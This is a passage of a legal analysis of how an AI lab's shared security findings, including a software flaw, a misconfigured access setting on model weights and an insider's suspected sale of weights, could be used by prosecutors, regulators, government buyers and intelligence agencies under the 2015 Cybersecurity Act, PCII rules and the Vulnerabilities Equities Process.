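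Other charges on the 2015 Act's list fit less well. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the main computer crime law merely by misusing information they are entitled to access, and the employee had legitimate access to the weights. An espionage charge under chapter 37 would generally require prosecutors to show that the weights related to national defense.

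If the PCII office accepted Finding C, prosecutors could use it for these charges and any others. The Justice Department could also arrange to get the logs to police in the buyer's country, which might matter if the only remaining copy of the weights is there.

The lab's own mistake could make the case harder to win. Federal law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The employee's lawyers could cite Finding B to argue that the lab did not, because several hundred people could read files meant for about twenty. The argument might fail, since reasonable measures do not have to be perfect, but it would still give the defense a reason to ask for everything the government knows about the lab's access controls.

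Under Section 1507(n) of the U.S. Code, prosecutors must still disclose shared indicators to the defense when another law requires it. *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to give the defendant material evidence that favors the defense. If the lab had also shared Finding B, and an agency working on the case held a copy, the prosecutors would probably have to turn it over.

The PCII law has no matching clause, but the result would probably be similar, because a statute cannot override a defendant's constitutional right to the evidence. In trade-secret prosecutions, federal law lets the judge limit the harm by issuing confidentiality orders, and lets the owner explain under seal why a secret should not be disclosed. A lab that wants the employee prosecuted should still assume that the defense will read about the lab's weaknesses.

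### When the lab is the suspect

The wrong access setting in Finding B was an honest mistake, not a false statement. But if the lab's managers assured a federal agency, a month after reading the assessment, that only twenty employees had been able to read the weights, Finding B would show that the assurance was false and that the managers knew it.

The 2015 Act's list leaves out the charges that prosecutors would most likely bring.

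| Possible charge against a lab | Is it in the listed parts of the criminal code? |
|---|---|
| Stealing a rival's trade secrets (chapter 90) | Yes |
| Breaking into a rival's computers (section 1030) | Yes |
| Making false statements to a federal agency (section 1001) | No |
| Defrauding the government on a large contract (section 1031) | No, although the listed range ends one section earlier |
| Wire fraud against customers or investors (section 1343) | No |
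| Destroying records to obstruct an investigation (section 1519) | No |

An unlisted charge could still qualify if the offense arose from a specific threat of serious economic harm. Prosecutors might argue that exposing valuable weights created such a threat and that the lie arose from it. The lab would have a good answer, since the assessors found no sign that anyone had exploited the setting. Its position would be weaker if its managers had lied to hide Finding C, because a suspected sale to a foreign buyer looks much more like a specific threat.

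Prosecutors could also cite Section 1507(c)(2), under which the Act does not affect "authorized law enforcement" activities. A court would more likely read that clause as preserving ordinary police powers, such as searches and interviews, than as allowing every use that helps an investigation. If it allowed every such use, Congress would have had no reason to list the crimes for which shared information may be used.

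These arguments don't matter under PCII. Lying to a federal agency is a criminal act, so prosecutors could use Finding B as evidence against the lab that submitted it.

### Subpoenas for the original records

Prosecutors do not need the shared copy if they can get the lab's own records, and the 2015 Act does not change their power to demand those records. Section 1504(c)(1)(E) preserves "voluntary or legally compelled participation" in federal investigations, and Section 1507(d) preserves any duty to provide information under another law. A grand jury could demand the assessors' report, the history of the access settings and the managers' emails, and prosecutors could use all of them even for crimes outside the Act's list of permitted uses for shared information.

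A grand jury can demand records without probable cause, and a complaint from a former employee or customer could be enough to start an investigation. A company cannot refuse by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because that right belongs only to individuals. If the lab commissioned the assessment through its lawyers, it might be able to withhold the report as privileged, but it could not withhold the access settings.

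The 2015 Act should still stop prosecutors from using Finding B as the reason for the subpoena, because its restriction covers any use, including looking for evidence of an unlisted crime. Under PCII, however, the submission itself could prompt the subpoena. Part 29 also protects copies that the submitter keeps, but only in proceedings "other than a criminal prosecution".

The lab could also lose the protection of the 2015 Act's limits gradually, without any subpoena. Suppose it emails CISA a few log entries from Finding C, and FBI agents then ask for the full logs, interviews with staff and a copy of the assessment. A lab that wants the thief caught will probably agree. The FBI could argue that the lab provided the extra material by voluntarily assisting an investigation, not by sharing under the Act. If agents noticed evidence of the managers' false assurance in that material, the Act's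 list of crimes might not restrict how they used it. The lab's lawyers should therefore decide what to provide at each stage and record which documents went to whom and on what terms.

### State and local police

The 2015 Act also permits state, tribal and local governments to use the indicators they receive for the same purposes as federal agencies (U.S. Code, section 1503(d)(4)(A)).

The cross-reference is hard for state prosecutors to use because the listed offenses are all federal. A district attorney charging the employee under a state trade-secret law could not simply cite chapter 90, but could argue that the crime arose from a specific threat of serious economic harm. That argument seems reasonable for weights that were very expensive to produce. A state charge against the lab for misleading customers would be harder to justify.

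Section 1507(k)(2) leaves in place state laws on authorized police practices, so state police could also seek the original records with their own warrants and subpoenas. Under PCII, a state may use a submission to investigate or prosecute any crime, subject to the federal coordination that Part 29 requires.

### The argument over criminal use

One argument for these exceptions is that companies whose information is stolen usually want the thief caught. A law that stopped the FBI from reading their evidence would force them to choose between legal protection and prosecution. It would also force officials to choose between breaking the law and ignoring a planned killing revealed in a shared log. Such exceptions are common. Stevens notes that federal laws protecting bank, medical, education and communications records generally let law enforcement obtain them.

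A complete ban could also let a company protect itself by reporting its own crime. According to Stevens, public interest groups similarly feared that the 2002 law's limit on civil lawsuits would shield infrastructure owners from liability under pollution, civil rights, consumer protection and workplace safety laws.

Privacy groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the 2015 Act would give police access to personal data without a warrant and let them use it to investigate crimes unrelated to cybersecurity. The wording of clause (iii) gives that objection some support. The bill the Senate passed in October 2015 required an "imminent" threat, but the final law requires only a "specific" one, which could be months away.

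Finding C illustrates both positions. The lab is a victim with a legitimate interest in prosecution. The employee never agreed to the sharing and may be innocent, yet the FBI could read their messages without asking a judge. The rule on removing unrelated personal information helps the employee only if the lab applies it carefully. The case for letting prosecutors use the logs is strong for the theft itself, because the theft is closely connected to the lab's reason for sharing them. The case is much weaker for PCII's exception, which would let prosecutors use the same logs to charge the employee with an unrelated tax offense.

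### Regulators and Finding B

Section 1504(d)(5)(D) prohibits federal, state, tribal and local governments from using shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities". The prohibition expressly includes enforcement actions, and it covers anything a company does to comply with mandatory standards. If no law required the lab to limit access to its weights, no regulator could use Finding B to fine the lab.

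The answer is less certain if the lab broke a rule. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as enacted, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. If the lab promised in its framework to limit access to twenty people, the wrong setting might violate that law. A regulator would argue that a violation is not a lawful activity, so the prohibition does not apply.

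The lab could reply that storing weights is a lawful activity even when a company does it badly. Regulators bring enforcement actions only when they think someone has broken a rule, so if "lawful" excluded every alleged violation, the reference to enforcement actions would have very little effect. The regulator would answer that the lab's reading makes the word "lawful" pointless. Because both readings leave part of the text with little effect, a lab should not assume that its own would win.

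Even if the prohibition did not apply, a federal regulator would need one of the five permitted purposes. An order to correct the access setting would probably serve a cybersecurity purpose. A fine for a setting the lab had already corrected would be harder to justify, although the regulator could argue that it would deter others. A penalty for misleading customers would be even harder to justify, because it would protect customers rather than an information system.

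The prohibition has an exception for writing rules. An agency with authority specifically over cybersecurity threats may use indicators to "inform the development or implementation of regulations" on information systems. Finding B could therefore contribute to a new rule on access to model weights, which the lab and its competitors would have to follow. A court should reject any argument that "implementation" includes fining violators, because that reading would largely cancel the ban on enforcement actions. An agency with only general authority over consumer protection cannot use the exception.

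Finding B has firmer protection if the office accepts it as PCII, because Part 29 bans collateral regulatory use without the lab's consent and makes no exception for writing rules. When several commenters objected that agencies might use PCII to police workplace safety or pollution, DHS replied in the Federal Register (2006) that the statute did not allow that use.

There is some doubt about which uses the word "collateral" covers. Workplace safety is plainly collateral to protecting infrastructure, but an agency that regulates the security of pipelines or power stations could claim that its work serves the law's purpose. The lab would cite DHS's explanation, which rejects "other regulatory purposes" in general terms. The lab would have the better argument if the agency fined it, but a weaker one if an official used Finding B to decide which security problems to study.

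Some commenters also warned that officials with two jobs could not forget in one what they had learned in the other. For example, an inspector who read Finding B while working as a security adviser might remember it during a later inspection. DHS promised to consider this problem when choosing who would receive a submission, and invited companies to discuss suitable restrictions with the program office before submitting. A lab should do so and tell the office which regulators it is worried about.

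The 2015 Act, like PCII, leaves a regulator free to demand the lab's own access records under other powers.

### Civil lawsuits

The 2015 Act stops people from suing the lab for sharing a finding, but not for the weakness that the finding describes. A customer who had paid for strict security could sue over the weakness in Finding B and demand the lab's own copy of the assessment. The Act would not prevent the customer from using that copy in the lawsuit.

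PCII's ban on direct use in civil cases helps more here. DHS included discovery in the ban because demanding a document is a direct use of it, and because companies would share less if litigants could obtain their submissions through discovery. DHS distinguished the opinions and conclusions in a submission from facts that a litigant obtains independently. A customer might therefore be unable to use the assessors' judgment that the lab's controls were inadequate, but could ask former employees whether they had been able to open the files.

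Stevens and DHS disagree about whether the ban covers lawsuits that the government brings. Stevens concluded in 2003 that it did not apply to regulatory or enforcement actions. In 2006, DHS interpreted it as covering civil litigation in any forum, whether or not the United States was a party. The statute's text supports DHS's reading when an agency goes to court, because it lists federal, state and local authorities among those who may not use the information in "any civil action". It is less clear that a penalty hearing inside an agency counts as a civil action. Stevens expected courts to defer to a reasonable interpretation by DHS, but the Supreme Court ended that form of deference in 2024, so judges would now interpret the statute themselves.

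If a company lies about its security to win a federal contract, the Justice Department can sue it under the False Claims Act, a civil law that allows the government to recover up to three times its losses. Oddly, the ban would prevent the department's civil lawyers from using the lab's PCII submission in that lawsuit, but its prosecutors could use it to charge the lab with a crime. Under the 2015 Act, neither the civil lawyers nor the prosecutors should be able to use the finding in an ordinary contract fraud case unless the government could connect the case to one of the permitted purposes.

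In a lawsuit under the securities laws, the PCII ban also does not protect documents that accompanied an offer or sale of securities. If a lab describes its security in a prospectus, submitting the prospectus to DHS does not stop investors from using it in such a lawsuit.

### Purchasing decisions

A government buyer may do more damage to a lab than a regulator could. Choosing a supplier is not normally regulation, so the 2015 Act's ban on regulatory use would probably not apply. The buyer would still need a permitted purpose, but rejecting the lab because its weak access controls could endanger military networks would plausibly serve a cybersecurity purpose.

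The rules for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) are harder to apply to purchasing. Rejecting the lab for a contract to help run the power grid would serve the security of critical infrastructure. Rejecting it for a contract to supply ordinary office software probably would not, although an official might call the decision "analysis". Part 29's ban on collateral regulatory use does not mention purchasing.

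The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows how severely the government can exclude a company, though it did not involve shared findings. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the dispute in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused to let its Claude models be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it.

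Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, one of the two laws that Hegseth invoked, a supply chain risk is the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that cited the contract negotiations, Anthropic's statements to the press and a fear of hidden backdoors. The court found that Anthropic could not access or alter its models after delivery, and that the government had resorted to arguing that it did not trust the company. Anthropic had also passed an 18-month vetting process for a top-secret facility clearance, and the department had identified no supply chain risk before March 2. The court ruled in August that the designation and the wider bans were unlawful.

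The Pentagon won under the other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713. The appeals court's order of April 8, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), also traces that designation to a refusal by Anthropic, not a security flaw. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do national security work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, wrote in November that the court probably would.

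If the Pentagon could persuade one court without a security finding, a real finding would presumably strengthen its case. Finding C involves an insider in contact with a foreign buyer, so it would fit the definition in Section 3252 better than a dispute over contract terms. But stealing a model is different from sabotaging one, and the Pentagon would still have to explain how the theft put its own systems at risk.

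The lab would have a better defense against a ban as broad as Hegseth's. An order that bars other companies from doing business with the lab resembles regulation of lawful activity more than a choice of supplier, so the 2015 Act should prevent officials from using a shared finding to justify the order.

The 2015 Act also does not authorize agencies to demand indicators as a condition of a contract. But if a contract validly requires a lab to report security incidents under another authority, the government can argue that the Act's limits do not cover those reports. A lab should check its federal contracts before assuming that a report is voluntary.

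The lab would find it hardest to challenge an unannounced decision not to buy from it. An official who had read Finding B could let the lab's contract expire, and the California court accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. A formal designation under Section 3252, by contrast, requires a written determination and notice to Congress, which gives the lab something to contest.

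## Use of shared findings in offensive and intelligence operations

An agency that learns of Finding A, the flaw in the virtualization software, could use it to break into foreign computers that run the same software. The NSA may well learn of it, because the Defense Department automatically receives the indicators that companies send to CISA. Neither the 2015 Act nor the PCII law directly addresses break-ins, so much depends on what officials are trying to achieve. Consider four operations:

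- A criminal gang has locked American hospitals out of their files. Officials use the flaw to enter the gang's server and shut it down.
- Someone has broken into an American power company. Officials use the flaw to search a foreign server that the intruder used and find out who it was.
- Officials use the flaw to read a foreign trade ministry's email before a negotiation.
- Officials use the flaw to plant hidden access in a foreign military's network, in case of a war.

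### The narrow reading of the 2015 Act

On the narrow reading, exploiting a shared flaw abroad does not protect an information system, so it is not a cybersecurity purpose and the Act prohibits it. For example, using the flaw to read a foreign trade ministry's email might help American negotiators, but it would not protect any computer.

The Act also lets agencies use an indicator to identify a security vulnerability. That purpose would justify checking which American systems contain Finding A, but not using the flaw against the ministry, because officials would already have identified the flaw by then.

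The NSA would breach the Act by adding Finding A to a collection of flaws for future spying, even if it never used the flaw, because the restriction also covers keeping information. But it could probably keep the report to protect military networks without telling the software's maker.

The definition of a defensive measure modestly supports this reading. Section 650 of the U.S. Code excludes measures that provide unauthorized access to someone else's system, which suggests that Congress did not regard such access as defense. However, the exclusion concerns measures that private companies operate and does not mention government operations.

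### The wide reading

Under the wide reading, officials sometimes have to disrupt attackers to protect American computers. The best example is shutting down the ransom gang's server, which protects the hospitals' systems from an actual threat. The definition of a cybersecurity purpose also does not limit where officials may act.

Clause (v) of Section 1504(d)(5)(A) gives firmer support, because it covers "disrupting" the listed crimes as well as investigating and prosecuting them. Computer hacking is a listed crime, so officials who shut down the gang's server are disrupting one. Nothing in the U.S. Code limits "disrupting" to arrests and court-ordered seizures, though a lab could argue for that reading.

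Congress allowed disruption in a clause about listed crimes, which weakens the case for other operations. The placement suggests that Congress did not mean to let officials disrupt whatever foreign computers they considered dangerous.

The search for the power company's intruder fits clause (ii), which covers identifying a cybersecurity threat, "including the source". Many foreign intelligence services hack American targets, so an agency could describe years of spying on one such service as identifying the source of threats. The word "solely" should prevent that if the agency also wants diplomatic or military secrets. But a single break-in by the agency can serve both purposes, and outsiders could not easily tell which one mattered.

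Reading the trade ministry's email is still hard to defend, because the government would have to argue that any intelligence that makes the country safer also protects its computers. If that argument were accepted, the list of permitted purposes would exclude almost nothing.

Even when an agency may use shared information for a particular purpose, it would still need a warrant, a presidential authorization or some other legal authority to break into a system.

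### The clauses on intelligence and the military

Two clauses could let the government avoid these limits. One is Section 1507(c)(2), under which the Act does not affect authorized intelligence activities. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* places this clause under the heading "Protection of sources and methods", between two provisions about protecting classified information. The clause therefore probably preserves agencies' existing operations and secrecy rules rather than letting them use companies' reports without limit. The activity must also be "authorized", which arguably excludes spying that subparagraph (B) prohibits.

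Section 1507(m) is a more serious problem for the lab because it provides that nothing in the Act limits the Defense Secretary's authority under 10 U.S.C. 394. That section, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, lets the Secretary conduct cyber operations to defend the United States and its allies "when appropriately authorized". The operations may be clandestine, may take place where there are no hostilities, and may include "preparation of the environment", a military term that can cover gaining access to an enemy's network before a conflict. Planting access in a foreign military's network fits that description closely.

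The government would argue that banning the use of Finding A in such an operation limits the Secretary's authority, which subsection (m) forbids. The lab would reply that the Secretary has authority to conduct operations, not to use any particular piece of information. The military could run the same operation with a different flaw. The list of permitted purposes also applies to "any Federal agency", with no exception for the Defense Department.

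The history of the clause supports both sides. In 2015 the military section covered only operations in response to malicious activity by a foreign power, and the heading of subsection (m) still describes it that way. In 2018 Congress broadened and renumbered the section and, in the same law, updated the reference to it in subsection (m). The government could argue that this update preserved the broader authority, while the lab could argue that changing a section number is a clerical correction and an unlikely way for Congress to weaken a promise to companies.

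The government would probably win if the military used Finding A to answer an attack already under way. It is much harder to predict whether the government would win in the case of the foreign military's network. Subsection (m) should not help the government in the case of the trade ministry, because Section 394 covers military operations, not ordinary foreign intelligence gathering. But the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, have long had the same head, so one official could oversee both kinds of operation.

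### Offensive use of PCII

If the PCII office accepts Finding A, officials may use it only for the 2002 law's purposes or in a criminal case. Stopping the attack on the hospitals and finding the power company's intruder would both serve the security of critical infrastructure. Reading the trade ministry's email would not, though an official might call it "analysis" or an "informational purpose", because those words appear in a list about infrastructure. Breaking into a ministry also goes beyond analysis, such as studying how the flaw works.

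The regulation, Part 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, uses more aggressive language, referring to "preemption" and "disruption" of terrorist threats to the homeland. These words appear in a condition about why companies submit information, not in the rule that restricts officials' use of it. But the condition describes these purposes as "appropriate", and the use restriction allows purposes "appropriate under the CII Act", so officials could read the two together. Even then, the language covers only terrorists, so it might allow an operation against a group planning to attack a dam but not one against a trade ministry.

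The criminal exception matters because the FBI also breaks into computers. In 2015 it used an undisclosed exploit to identify visitors to Playpen, a website for sharing child sexual abuse material. Under either law, the FBI could use Finding A in a similar case if it had the right warrant.

PCII has no clause like Section 1507(m), so it gives the lab a stronger argument against military use.

| Operation | The 2015 Act | PCII |
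|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the ransom gang's server | Probably permitted, because it disrupts a listed crime | Probably permitted |
| Identifying the power company's intruder | Probably permitted, because it identifies the source of a threat | Probably permitted |
| Reading the trade ministry's email | Probably prohibited | Probably prohibited |
| Planting access in a foreign military's network | Uncertain because of Section 1507(m) | Probably prohibited, unless officials can tie it to protecting infrastructure |

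### Searching internet traffic with companies' indicators

An intelligence agency can use a lab's report without exploiting any flaw. In June 2015 *The New York Times* and ProPublica used documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report on secret Justice Department memos from 2012. The memos allowed the NSA to search internet cables on American soil, without individual warrants, for signs of foreign hacking. The agency could look for internet addresses and "cybersignatures" (patterns typical of a particular intrusion) that it could link to foreign governments. It had also sought permission to pursue hackers it could not link to a government.

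These reports appeared while the Senate was considering the bill that became the 2015 Act. Privacy advocates objected that companies would supply the NSA with new search terms. A search for hackers' traffic can also collect the files they stole, including Americans' personal data. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had already warned that an information-sharing bill without adequate privacy protections was a surveillance bill by another name. The bill's sponsors answered that sharing was voluntary and that companies would have to remove irrelevant personal information.

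The final text does not settle the objection in the critics' favor. Clause (ii) covers the source of a threat, so if the lab shared the address of the outside machine in Finding C, the NSA could use it to look for whoever received the weights. The agency would still need separate surveillance authority. A lab might welcome the search, but other users of the same server would have had no say in it.

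### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government has a procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw like Finding A secret. It had used flaws offensively since at least the 1990s but had no process for weighing different agencies' interests until 2010, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. The current rules, set out in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favor disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. They apply when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, which can include hearing about it from a company.

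The process has five main steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known submits it to the NSA, which acts as the secretariat. The agency recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting knowledge of it.
2. The NSA notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object.
3. If the agencies cannot settle a disagreement, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary.
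4. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to inform the maker within seven business days. If not, the board reconsiders the flaw every year.

The board has members from the seven entities that receive indicators under the 2015 Act, plus the State Department, the CIA and the White House budget office. The Defense Department's representatives include the NSA and Cyber Command. The board can also choose a middle course, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

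The members weigh four sets of interests. The defensive questions include how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely adversaries are to discover the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The operational questions include how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, military or police work, and whether another method would work. They also consider the effect on relations with industry, and with other countries, if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

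Finding A would present a conflict because both American organizations and foreign intelligence targets run the software. The lab's best argument may be that companies would have good reason to stop reporting flaws if they learned that the NSA had exploited one that a company had reported in confidence.

The process would not cover Finding B, because the policy excludes misconfigurations. If an NSA analyst read about the lab's wrong access setting and guessed that a foreign AI lab with the same storage system had made the same mistake, no board would review the idea. The use restrictions in the 2015 Act or the PCII rules would still apply if the lab had shared the finding under them.

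The policy also makes exceptions for partner agreements and sensitive operations, with details in a classified annex. An agency reports flaws covered by these exceptions to the board's chair without putting them to the normal vote. Contracts have also kept flaws out of review. In 2016 the FBI said it could not submit the method that unlocked a San Bernardino attacker's iPhone because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. A lab could accidentally cause a similar problem if it makes an agency promise to tell nobody about Finding A, because the agency might treat that promise as a reason not to disclose the flaw. Any confidentiality agreement should expressly allow the agency to inform the product's maker.

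The policy appears to exempt flaws that come from security research or incident response and that people intend to disclose quickly. A lab that asks CISA to get a flaw patched could cite that exemption, though whether it applies depends on what officials intend to do with the report.

The process cannot override the 2015 Act, so a vote by the board to keep Finding A for reading foreign ministries' email would not make that use lawful. The board's members might, however, accept the wide reading of the Act.

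### What the published numbers reveal

The latest figures that the government appears to have published cover fiscal 2023. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time that year. The other ten were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the government had known about them for some time before disclosing them.

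The appendix does not include the number of flaws that the government kept, so nobody outside the government can calculate what share it discloses. Intelligence officials do not track how many of the disclosed flaws their makers patched. Congress receives a more detailed classified report, which includes how many flaws the agencies excluded from review, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

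Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a cybersecurity scholar, had used interviews, public documents and budget figures to estimate that the NSA's secret collection probably held dozens of exploitable flaws, not hundreds. He had only moderate confidence in the estimate, which is now ten years old and predates AI systems that can find flaws in bulk.

### Operations by private companies

The presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, August 12, 2026) orders a program in which vetted American companies would help the government spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. Each company must sign a contract with the Justice Department or DHS, and the program's two directors must approve every operation in writing.

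The program cannot target part of a foreign government or a group that a government wholly directs. But officials must assume a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that this definition of an independent group can include criminals who receive state support.

Section 2(a)(iii) matters most to a lab. It lets participating companies make commercial agreements with other businesses and receive "any threat information collected in the course of those entities' normal business activities". The participating companies may use the information to propose operations. The memorandum does not define "threat information", so the term could cover both Finding A and the logs in Finding C. The memorandum does not require a lab to share either one.

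The memorandum does not mention the 2015 Act, but it requires the program to follow applicable law. The Act would probably impose little restraint here. An operation against criminal hackers normally disrupts a crime listed in the Act, and the Act allows a federal "agent" to use indicators for that purpose. An agency could give Finding A to a participating company under its control for an operation against the ransom gang, and argue that the company is an agent.

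The lab's contractors may be a greater risk. If the firm that assessed the lab later joins the program, or sells threat information to a company that has joined, Finding A could become part of a proposed operation even though the lab never told the government about it. ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* advises customers of security firms to negotiate for advance notice, a clause that keeps their data out of the program, and a right to audit what the firm discloses. A lab should settle these terms before the assessment starts.

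Participating companies must also disclose their threat-information agreements to the program's coordinating center. According to ComplexDiscovery, it is unclear whether they must identify their customers, and whether they will carry out break-ins themselves or only propose them. The program's operating procedures were due around October 11, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them.

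Intelligence agencies may object to some of these operations because using a flaw can reveal it to the target. The NSA, for example, might not want a company to use Finding A against a minor criminal gang. The memorandum requires the procedures to account for other government interests and to coordinate operations with the intelligence agencies. It does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

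### How likely someone else is to find the flaw

Keeping Finding A secret becomes more dangerous if other people are likely to discover it. Let *r* be the chance that someone else finds a flaw in a given year. The chance that nobody finds it that year is 1 − *r*, and the chance that nobody finds it in *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, if the rate stays the same. The chance of at least one independent discovery is therefore:

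1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

At 5.7 percent a year, the chance over three years is 16 percent. At 20 percent a year, it is 49 percent.

Two studies published in 2017 estimated how often different people independently discover the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept for its own use, and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of them in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in browsers and phone software, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The difference may partly reflect which flaws they studied, since skilled hackers tend to keep flaws that are hard to find, while many researchers search popular browsers for flaws to report.

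AI has since changed the pace of discovery:

- The number of flaws published each month doubled in 2026, and half of those that AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.
- Anthropic's Glasswing program found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. In the portion that reviewers checked, 90.6 percent were real, according to the July newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).
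- The same newsletter reported Epoch AI's count of roughly 1,500 serious flaws published in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.
- The security company Mandiant used an AI system to find more than 100 critical flaws in two days during one investigation, according to an August issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026).

Attackers can also use AI to find vulnerabilities. Google concluded that hackers had used an AI model to discover and exploit a previously unknown flaw that bypassed two-factor authentication, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes AI-enabled discovery as emerging in both the United States and China.

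None of these figures measures how often two people find the same flaw. If popular software contains an enormous number of flaws, many searchers could each find different ones. Duplicates still seem likely to increase, because different teams are using similar models to examine the same widely used programs. If the annual rate rose to a hypothetical 50 percent, the chance over three years would be 88 percent. The figures from 2017 are probably too low for a flaw like Finding A.

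A higher rate of rediscovery strengthens the case for disclosure, because a secret flaw would stay useful for less time and Americans would face a greater risk while the government kept it. Agencies could also give up one flaw more easily if AI helped them find another. But an agency might hurry to exploit a flaw before somebody else reported it. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Michael Daniel (2026), who oversaw the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in the Obama White House, argue that the coming increase in discovered flaws requires changes to that process.

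Faster discovery also makes it easier for the NSA to find Finding A independently, and both laws leave an agency free to use what it obtains that way. The rates above count discovery by anyone, so they do not give the NSA's own chance of finding it. That chance might be low for most software and high for products that the NSA's foreign targets use. An analyst who had read the lab's report would know exactly where to look, and neither law requires the NSA to separate the people who read companies' reports from those who search for flaws.

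### Reporting Finding A

The lab should normally tell the software's maker before CISA, or at the same time, so that the maker can start work on a patch immediately. The policy behind the Vulnerabilities Equities Process treats a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it, so the board could no longer keep it secret. An agency could still exploit the flaw until users install the patch, but it would be a poor basis for a long operation.

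If the maker does not respond, CISA can apply pressure by publishing the flaw, which its disclosure policy allows as early as 45 days after CISA first tries to contact the maker. A lab that reports to CISA should ask it to handle the flaw under that policy and to confirm in writing when it has contacted the maker.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse offers another route. Executive Order 14409 does not list keeping flaws for offensive use among the clearinghouse's tasks, but it made the NSA's director one of the officials consulted in setting it up. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, says that Gold Eagle sends flaws to makers through the platform that CISA already uses for disclosure, and suggests that the terms of participation could provide protections that the 2015 Act does not. Before sending anything, the lab should check whether those terms include a commitment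 to tell the maker by a particular date.

The lab should protect its own systems without waiting for the patch, because it runs the vulnerable software too and secret flaws can leak. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Criminals and foreign governments reused them, including in the WannaCry attack, which spread to hundreds of thousands of computers even though Microsoft had already released a patch.

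### Whether anyone could trace an operation to the lab's report

Suppose the lab reports Finding A only to CISA, and three years later researchers discover that somebody has used the flaw against a foreign ministry. The timing would look suspicious but prove little, because another country could have found the flaw independently and used it. Even if the researchers recognized the NSA's tools, they would not know where the agency had learned of the flaw.

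A rough calculation shows how rediscovery weakens the evidence that the lab's report was the source of the attack. Suppose the lab originally saw a 5 percent chance that an American agency would misuse its report and a 16 percent chance that someone else would find the flaw within three years. Suppose also that the two events were equally likely to lead to the attack, ignoring the small chance that both occurred. After the attack, the probability that the report was the source would be 5/(5 + 16), or about 24 percent. If the chance of independent discovery were 49 percent, it would fall to 5/(5 + 49), or about 9 percent.

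A lab is more likely to be able to prove that a government tool used its findings if it keeps a dated copy of everything it sent. If an unusual file name or harmless mistake in the lab's demonstration code also appeared in a leaked government tool, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. However, a careful agency would rewrite the code, and most tools never leak.

Government records could give a much better answer. The NSA might have recorded when it first learned of Finding A, and DHS might have recorded when it passed on the lab's report. An investigator with access to both records could compare the dates to see whether the NSA already knew. The lab has no such access, so it would probably never find out unless an official investigated or someone leaked the records.

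## Whether misuse would be discovered and punished

An official who misused a company's finding would run little risk of being caught or punished. The audits that Congress requires focus on personal data and on whether agencies share enough information. The criminal penalty in the PCII law punishes leaks, and neither that law nor the 2015 Act lets a company sue the government for damages.

### The controls in the 2015 Act

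Section 1504(a)(3)(C) of the U.S. Code requires the government's procedures to include "audit capabilities" and "appropriate sanctions" for officials who "knowingly and willfully" act without authority. Neither requirement is demanding. A system that logs who opens each file could satisfy the first, even if no one reads the log. The Act does not define an appropriate sanction and creates no crime, so the likely penalty is workplace discipline, from a reprimand to dismissal.

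The words "knowingly and willfully" also protect officials who follow bad legal advice. Suppose the NSA's lawyers approve an operation as serving a cybersecurity purpose, and an analyst then uses Finding A, the flaw in the virtualization software, to read a foreign trade ministry's email. The lawyers would probably be wrong, but the analyst would have a good defense.

Other criminal laws do not fill the gap. The Trade Secrets Act covers only disclosure. The main computer crime law does not cover officials who misuse records they may lawfully open. A police officer who had searched a license plate database in exchange for money won on that ground in *Van Buren v. United States*.

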